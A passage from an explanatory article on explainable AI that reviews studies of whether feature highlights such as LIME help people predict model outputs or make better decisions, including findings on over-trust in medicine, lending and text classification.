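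In one experiment, 200 people saw jagged curves and were told that an AI sorted them into two classes. Each curve's class depended on a peak or valley hidden among similar bumps, and a highlight marked the position of that peak or valley more or less correctly. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average accuracy |
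|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance. Guessing would give 50%, so people learned almost nothing at 70% and below. That is worrying for LIME, which found only about half to three quarters of the planted pattern in Zhao and colleagues' traffic-sign test. People can often guess what matters in a photograph but could not with these curves, so the threshold may well be different for pictures.

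Even in the group with fully correct highlights, some people scored very high and others stayed close to 50%. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI was using. The study had no group without highlights, though the researchers had designed the curves so that the right bump would be hard to find without a highlight.

People's ratings of an explanation do not reliably show whether it helped them. In the curve experiment, ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. Hase and Bansal found no clear link between the two. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. This is another reason to give little weight to user ratings when comparing LIME variants.

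### Deciding with a model's help

Doctors and loan officers usually need to decide whether to follow the model's output, not predict it, because they can already see it. An explanation improves their decisions only if it looks different when the model is wrong, and often it doesn't. For example, a classifier that wrongly labels a sarcastic review as positive may highlight "brilliant", which looks like a good reason for that label.

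On average, adding an explanation to AI advice improves people's performance only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People who received AI advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants), which means that a typical person with explanations would outperform about 54% of those with advice alone. For explanations that score or highlight features, the difference from advice alone was 0.11.

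Even these numbers may be too high. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag left out studies that asked people to predict the model's output, so his result does not conflict with the gains found with tabular data and in the husky experiment. He also cites a 2020 experiment by Carton and colleagues in which such explanations did not help people detect mistakes made by a toxic-comment classifier.

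An average effect near zero can hide harm in some cases. Lai and colleagues review several studies in which people followed a wrong prediction more often when it came with an explanation than when it came alone. The usual account of this over-trust is that people who lack the time or ability to study an explanation treat its mere presence as a sign that the system is reliable. The relevance filter for film reviews reduced over-trust compared with unfiltered highlights, but no group in that experiment saw predictions without highlights, so the experiment did not test whether filtered highlights cause more over-trust than none.

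In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied why people over-trust AI advice. They had 200 people classify prices with advice from an AI, with or without an explanation of the features behind each recommendation, and counted how often someone gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent made this mistake less often, other things being equal. But explanations also led people to think the system more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes went with making the mistake more often. The researchers found no comparable effect on how often people gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. They assigned the explanations at random but not the attitudes, so it is less certain that the attitudes affected the mistakes than that the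 explanations affected the attitudes.

Full-sentence explanations sometimes have the same problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on AI predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and decisions took longer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports more favourable results. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People did not become measurably worse at overriding wrong advice.

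Results in medicine appear better, though some of the improvement may come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions found better diagnoses, and four found no significant change. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included SmoothGrad highlights, but that gain is for the whole system, not the highlights alone. The review also found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, which is useful only when the AI's advice is reliable. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in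 unreliable ones. But clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and explanations occasionally made them accept more of the incorrect ones.

The newsgroup workers had an easier job than these clinicians because they only had to notice that a word should never count as evidence. Rejecting "Posting" once improved the classifier for every later post. Highlights seem best suited to this kind of inspection, in which someone who knows the subject checks a model for flaws she can see and name before others rely on it. They also help people predict what a model will do when it uses a few columns of a table, provided the display includes the negative weights. Highlights seem less useful to the doctor with the flu patient. A patient ID on the list would be a clear warning, but three sensible symptoms are only weak evidence that the prediction is right.
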